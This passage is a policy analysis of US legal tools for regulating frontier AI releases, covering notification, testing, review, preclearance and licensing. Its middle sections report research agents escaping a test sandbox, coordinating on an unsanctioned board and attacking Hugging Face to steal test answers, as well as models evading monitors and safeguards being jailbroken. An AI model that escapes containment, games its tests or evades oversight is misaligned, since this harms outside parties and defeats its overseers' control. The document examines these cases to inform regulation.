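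The government must show that a content-neutral restriction is substantially related to an important interest. A restriction based on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. One that did was a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would help defend a law aimed at biological weapons, but that some judges might find loss of control over AI too abstract.

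Where a licensing system does restrict speech, the leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required several safeguards:

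1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.
2. Any restraint before a court rules must be as short as possible and only preserve the existing situation.
3. A court must reach a final decision promptly.

The censor must also either issue the license or go to court within a "specified brief period", as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968). The Court found Chicago's system too slow because it could take 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge.

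These safeguards nearly reverse the burden of proof and default rule of drug approval. If a court treated the release of a model as protected speech, it would almost certainly strike down a preclearance requirement with no deadline. A review with a short deadline, after which officials had to allow the release or ask a judge to stop it, would have a good chance of being upheld. Congress can copy the drug system's burden of proof only if courts treat a model mainly as a machine rather than as speech.

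In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in public parks did not need the *Freedman* safeguards because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and judicial review. An AI agency would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it published capability thresholds and judged every model by them. A developer could more easily challenge a standard such as "acceptable to the secretary."

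Notification compels a developer to speak, though it doesn't delay anyone's speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. A duty to report a model's release date or test scores is easier to defend, because the answers are factual. A developer would have a stronger case against a duty to describe catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about it.

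### Notice and a chance to correct

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act protects a licensed developer against sudden withdrawal of its license. Before the agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the license, it must warn the developer in writing and give it a chance to comply. If an inspector found that a developer had stored weights on a poorly secured server, for example, the developer could fix the problem and keep its license.

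Because the Act defines a license broadly, this protection should also cover a one-time approval of a model. It would not cover an unpublished "green light" from officials, because the developer would have no formal permission for section 558(c) to protect. The protection did not help Anthropic in June 2026. Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement rather than withdrawing a license, and in any case Congress has exempted export decisions from section 558.

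The exceptions for willful conduct and for public health, interest or safety could both matter for AI. Courts have generally held that willfulness covers both deliberate violations and gross neglect of a known duty, so a developer that hid test results from inspectors would lose its second chance. If a released model turned out to help people make a nerve agent, the safety exception would apply even if the developer had done nothing wrong. An agency could be tempted to claim urgency every time it acted against a frontier model, so Congress might require it to give written reasons.

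The Constitution adds protection that Congress cannot remove. Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not take away a person's property without due process of law, but a mere hope of receiving a benefit does not count as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when a state university did not renew it. A developer applying for its first license is in much the same position. A developer that already holds a license has a stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing on fault before suspending the license of an uninsured driver who had been in an accident.

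Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licenses expire unless the holder renews them. They worry that a company may spend heavily on a model long before applying for approval, then claim that the spending gave it a right to release it.

How much process a developer is due depends on what it stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden on the government. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. In 1908, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a warehouse without hearing the owner first, because the owner could sue later. A model that was helping attackers disable hospitals would surely also justify acting before a hearing.

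Even where no license exists, a developer may have a due process claim if the government stops a previously lawful business. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to give up its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company was still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic, which complained that it had received only verbal evidence about Fable 5, could have made a similar argument. If it had won, it would have received the evidence and a chance to respond, but it might still not have been allowed to turn the model back on.

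A developer singled out by an agency could also argue that the agency denied it equal protection. It would have to show that the agency treated it differently from similar companies without a rational basis, and judges would rarely find that in a national security case.

| Instrument | Authority needed | Likely challenge | Strength of the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | A statute that compels reports; the Defense Production Act might do for some | Compelled speech, or a statute stretched too far | Weak for factual reports under a clear statute; moderate for opinions about risk or reliance on an old law |
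| **Voluntary testing** | None beyond an agency's ordinary power to run the program | Coercion disguised as consent | Weak without evidence of a threat |
| **Consultation** | None for advice; a statute if the exchange is compulsory | Coercion, or lack of authority for a compulsory exchange | Weak for genuine advice; strong if officials compel it without a statute |
| **Review** | A statute that lets officials delay a release and object to it | Lack of authority; prior restraint | Strong without a statute; fairly weak with a short deadline, clear standards and quick access to a court |
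| **Preclearance** | An express statute for releases in general; export law may cover some transfers abroad | Major questions; prior restraint | Strong under an old, vague law; moderate under a clear new one, and higher if the wait is open-ended or officials judge content |
| **License** | An express statute, including power to set conditions and revoke | The same as for preclearance, plus section 558(c) and due process at withdrawal | Strong under an old, vague law; moderate under a new one; weak against a justified emergency suspension with a prompt hearing |

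## What each instrument can do about catastrophic risk

A licensing law could survive every court challenge and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. To prevent one by controlling a model's release, a government has to succeed at four steps:

1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to the dangerous model, and the developer complies.
2. **Detection.** Somebody finds the danger before the release.
3. **Stopping.** Somebody who knows about the danger blocks, delays or restricts the release.
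4. **Effectiveness.** Stopping the release actually prevents the harm.

The harm can happen if any one of these fails. The power to block a release doesn't help if tests missed the model's danger, or if thieves already have a copy of the weights.

### One model under six instruments

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The company has tested Heron only on weakly defended networks, so it underestimates the model's hacking ability. Heron's safeguards block most hacking requests, but a patient attacker can get around them. The company plans to release Heron in six weeks and run it on its own servers.

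Under *notification*, the company sends officials the release date and a summary of its risk assessment. Since the assessment is wrong, officials read that Heron is only moderately dangerous. If the company had found the danger, officials could have used the six weeks to warn hospitals and power companies, but they couldn't have postponed the release.

*Voluntary testing* helps most with detection. If the company agrees, government testers can switch off Heron's safeguards, try it on a harder network and learn within days what it can do. A company that had made an honest mistake would probably then delay the release, but one that suspected the results would be bad could refuse the test.

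In *consultation*, officials might ask why the company never tried Heron on a defended network, which could lead to a better test. They might also suggest giving Heron to network defenders first, but the company can ignore both ideas.

Under a *review*, the company must submit Heron, and officials have 30 days to object. They can stop the release if testers find the danger on day 12, but if the testers are busy with another model and don't find it until day 34, Heron will already be on sale.

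*Preclearance* keeps Heron off the market until the tests are finished, however long they take. Officials could still approve it by mistake if they relied on the company's own tests.

A *license* also applies after the release. Officials can require the company to store the weights securely and log how customers use Heron, and they can suspend the license when an attack appears in the logs. Because Heron runs on the company's servers, a suspension would cut off all users, including the attackers.

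| | Coverage | Detection | Stopping | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Includes unwilling developers | Adds only what the developer found | Adds no power | Gives others time to prepare |
| **Voluntary testing** | Willing developers only | Strong, with full access | Developer decides | Can improve safeguards |
| **Consultation** | Usually willing developers only | May prompt better tests | Persuasion only | Little change |
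| **Review** | Includes unwilling developers | Strong if testers finish in time | Government can object until the deadline | Depends on who already has the model |
| **Preclearance** | Includes unwilling developers | Strong, with no deadline that releases the model | Government can refuse | Depends on who already has the model |
| **License** | Includes unwilling developers | Continues after release | Government can refuse, suspend or revoke | Can add security and monitoring |

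### An illustrative calculation

The overall chance of prevention is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

**prevention = coverage × detection × stopping × effectiveness**

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose coverage is 0.9, detection 0.5, stopping 0.3 and effectiveness 0.9. The low figure for stopping represents a voluntary scheme, in which a developer that learns of a danger usually releases the model anyway. The product is 0.12, so the scheme prevents about 12% of cases. If a power to block releases raises stopping to 0.9, the scheme prevents about 36%.

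The result also depends heavily on detection:

| Detection | Stopping at 0.3 | Stopping at 0.9 | Stopping at 0.9, but half the danger arises before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| **0.5** | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| **0.8** | 19% | 58% | 29% |

With poor tests, even a strong power to block releases prevents only 15% of cases. If half the danger arises before release, a rule about releases can prevent at most half of the cases.

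The calculation also assumes that officials can strengthen one step without weakening another. Developers might share less with testers who could block their models. Starting from 12%, tripling the chance of stopping would achieve nothing if it also cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.17. A compulsory scheme can't rely on goodwill, so it needs a right of access to the model and penalties for hiding results.

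### Danger before release

According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company used only internally was the main cause of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A rule about releases would not have applied to that model.

The trouble had started in May, when OpenAI's agents began using an internal server for software packages to communicate with each other. In early July they compromised the server and caused an outage, and they later used a previously unknown flaw in the server to escape their isolated test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

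*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role five days later.

The incident shows that a model can attack outsiders before any customer has used it, but it caused nothing close to mass casualties, so it can't show how much of the catastrophic danger arises before release. It also shows that detecting a dangerous ability isn't always the weakest step. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI concluded that its customer guardrails would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, so extending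 such guardrails to its own tests might have helped more than another test of ability.

Testers have to let a model attempt the behavior they fear, and this also caused trouble in the British government's own cyber tests that July. In October, federal agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published advice on isolating models during tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject, but it is voluntary. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

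### What tests find and what they miss

Testers are probably best at finding hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in.

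*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the target system in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so testers could easily fit this kind of test into a 30-day review.

The result was clear, but its meaning for a release decision is not. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

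- No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion.
- The testers had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- An error in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended.

Other conditions made the task harder. No human guided the models, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters a great deal for misuse.

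Different tests can give different impressions of the same model. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest "Elite" ones. A regulator that set its threshold at the Elite level would have let the model through, while one that used Zero Energy would have stopped it. Officials need to choose thresholds before they see a model's results, or they could pick whichever test supported the decision they wanted.

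AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on December 1. OpenAI released the model even though the risk had been detected, and its own rating at launch was "Critical" for hacking ability.

That may have been reasonable, because AISI had tested the model without its safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. But in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is a large improvement but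 still within reach of a determined criminal.

Loss of control is harder to test for, and may be getting harder. Testers and developers often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. If the model plans something harmful there, a monitor can catch it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

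AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. These models were following instructions, so the tests don't show that models hide plans of their own accord, but the results suggest that a clean result will become weaker evidence of safety. This would also weaken licensing, since an agency that checks a model after release would often depend on the same kind of monitoring.

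### Who would do the testing

To test models, a government agency mostly needs people who can design tests like Zero Energy and replace them when models become too capable for them. Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, twelve runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, but building the test network took five months and the help of a security company, SpecterOps. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

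CAISI has little money for such people. Congress gave it $10 million of the $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request for more money published by the advocacy group ARI. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts current funding at $11 million and requests $28 million for fiscal year 2027, while the think tank IFP cites an operating budget of $15 million. By any of these figures, CAISI has far less than its British counterpart, whose annual budget is about eight times as large according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

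That Associated Press article also describes unstable leadership. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Staff have left, and officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence, but critics fear that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

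A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee that recruiting skilled testers "does require resources", FedScoop reported. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's current duties are not written into law, so even a budget the size of AISI's might not give it enough authority.

Suppose CAISI could finish only half of its tests within a review period. In the illustrative calculation, detection would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a review with strong powers would prevent 18% of cases instead of 36%. Under preclearance, the same shortage of testing capacity would delay both safe and dangerous models. Congress would face pressure to shorten the tests. Experience with drug regulation also suggests that officials may hurry even when no default forces them to.

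### Weights that nobody can recall

If Heron's developer had published the model's weights, officials could not have undone the release by suspending a license. Preclearance is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which the voluntary federal framework reportedly leaves out.

Safeguards also work poorly on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, and that developers can't monitor private copies or ban dangerous users. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. Each attempt at a simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in the comparison.

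Open models also limit what a government gains by blocking a closed one. AISI found that two leading open models, both Chinese, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the US government blocked Heron and the gap stayed the same, anyone might be able to download a model with similar hacking ability within about half a year.

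Half a year is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. The estimate is also uncertain and covers only hacking. AISI doesn't assume that open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open models take longer than half a year to catch up, a stop will give defenders more time.

Closed models can catch up even faster. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI reached roughly the same level as Anthropic soon after Mythos Preview appeared. AISI attributed this to general improvements in programming and autonomy, not to hacking-specific training. A rule that covered every frontier developer would therefore be much more effective than a letter to one company. The 0.9 for effectiveness is probably too high for a stop that covers one company or lasts for years, but it may be reasonable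 for a short stop that covers all the leading companies.

### Misuse, loss of control and theft

A release rule works best against *misuse*, because most criminals can't use a model until its developer offers it to the public. Officials can block the release, limit it to customers the developer has vetted, or require better safeguards. They can't do much about an employee who misuses the model before release.

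*Loss of control* can begin as soon as a model can act on its own. A developer may give an unreleased model access to its code, its servers and its next training run, so oversight that starts at release could come after the most dangerous period. A government would need rules about internal deployment, such as requirements for independent monitoring and limits on what the model may change.

Blocking a release does not prevent theft of the model's weights. They stay on the developer's servers, and a thief who copied them could remove the model's safeguards. *Certified Safe* gives theft as one of the main reasons to regulate from early development through post-deployment. For this risk, inspectors would have to test the developer's security instead of the model, and do so before a theft, because an order to the developer would come too late afterward. An agency that found a serious weakness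 could order the company to fix it before continuing the training run.

| Risk | When it can begin | What a release rule can do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Mostly at release | Block or limit access, require safeguards | Monitoring of customers, better defenses |
| **Loss of control** | During training, testing or internal use | Reduce outside access to the model | Rules on internal use, isolated test environments |
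| **Theft of weights** | Once the weights exist | Almost nothing | Security standards and inspections throughout development |

If government access meant giving testers or trusted partners their own copies of a model, attackers would have more places to steal it from. Testing the model on the developer's servers would avoid this, but officials would then have to trust the company to show them the version it planned to release.

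### The costs of error

Officials can err by allowing the release of a dangerous model or by holding back a harmless one. Stricter tests make the first error less common but usually make the second more common.

Suppose that developers submit 100 models over several years and that four are dangerous. The government's tests identify two of these but also wrongly flag a tenth of the 96 harmless models, so officials hold back two dangerous models and about ten harmless ones. If each unnecessary delay costs society $500 million, the total is about $5 billion. That would be worth paying if each of the two dangerous models had more than about a 0.5% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a test with many false alarms can still be worthwhile when the possible harm is very large. A test for ordinary harms, such as rude answers, could not justify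 the same delays.

Delaying a model's release can itself cause harm, especially in cybersecurity, because the ability that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find and fix them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that tools with this ability could help defense more than attack, provided defenders can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Willison argues that unequal access to the best models is already making software harder to secure. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, British officials are exploring frontier models for public-sector cyber defense. A total block on Heron would also deprive those officials of it.

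Giving defenders early access would reduce this drawback, but many of the organizations that most need help would miss out. A large bank can get on a list of trusted partners and has engineers who can use the model, but a small hospital probably has neither advantage. Early access works better if the partners include the companies that make widely used software, because their fixes protect everyone who installs the updates.

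Foreign competition is a stronger objection to long delays than to short ones. With a lead of four to seven months, a 30-day review takes up a modest part of the time before a comparable open model appears, while a 180-day wait could take up all of it. American customers might then choose a foreign model that no official had examined. A delayed release doesn't have to slow research, because the developer can keep improving its models during the wait. Restricting internal use as well might be necessary to prevent a loss of control, but it would slow research and so harm competitiveness more.

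The two mistakes also differ in how visible they are. If Heron helped criminals shut down a power grid, everyone would know that officials had approved the model. If a hospital suffered an attack because it couldn't use Heron to find a flaw, hardly anyone would blame the agency. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, while the developer has a reason to be too optimistic because it expects revenue from the model.

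### Combining instruments by level of risk

A government doesn't have to choose one instrument for every model. Anderljung and colleagues propose that the assessed risk determine whether and how a developer may deploy a model, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release at all. The same idea can determine which legal instrument applies:

| Level | What puts a model there | Instrument | Purpose |
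|---|---|---|---|
| **All frontier models** | General capability or training compute | Notification and incident reports | Tell officials which models exist |
| **Possibly dangerous** | Results of early tests, or performance near that of the best models | Compulsory testing and a 30-day review | Find the danger in time |
| **Dangerous, on the developer's servers** | A published threshold, such as breaking into a hardened network unaided | A license covering internal use, security and release | Control the model before and after release |
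| **Dangerous, with open weights** | The same threshold | Preclearance | Prevent an irreversible mistake |

Under this scheme, officials would learn about Heron during its training. Early tests would place it in the second level, and reviewers would then find that it belonged in the third. The company could then give Heron to software makers and other defenders for a few months before releasing it generally with stronger safeguards. Most other models would stay in the first two levels, so the agency could assign its few experts to the hardest cases.

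Rules that cover a model before its release could reduce risk more than a stronger power to block the release would. In the earlier illustration, half the danger arises before release and the scheme prevents 18% of cases. Raising the chance of stopping from 0.9 to 1 would increase the total only to 20%. Adding a rule on internal use that prevented 30% of the pre-release danger would instead increase the total to 33%.

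Under a tiered scheme, a developer might train a model to score just below a threshold, or stop testing once it had the result it wanted. Officials could respond by keeping some tests secret and examining a random sample of models from the lower tiers. They would also have to move a model to a higher tier when users discovered new abilities.

The thresholds would need frequent revision, because hacking tests that seemed very hard in April 2026 were much less informative by December. So Congress would have to let an agency revise the thresholds under a clear standard.

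The highest levels would also require the most from an agency that has only begun to build its expertise. Congress could start with notification and compulsory testing and add licensing later, but OpenAI is already selling models that it rates Critical. In the meantime, officials would need a narrow emergency power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, to stop a demonstrably dangerous model without having to judge every other release.
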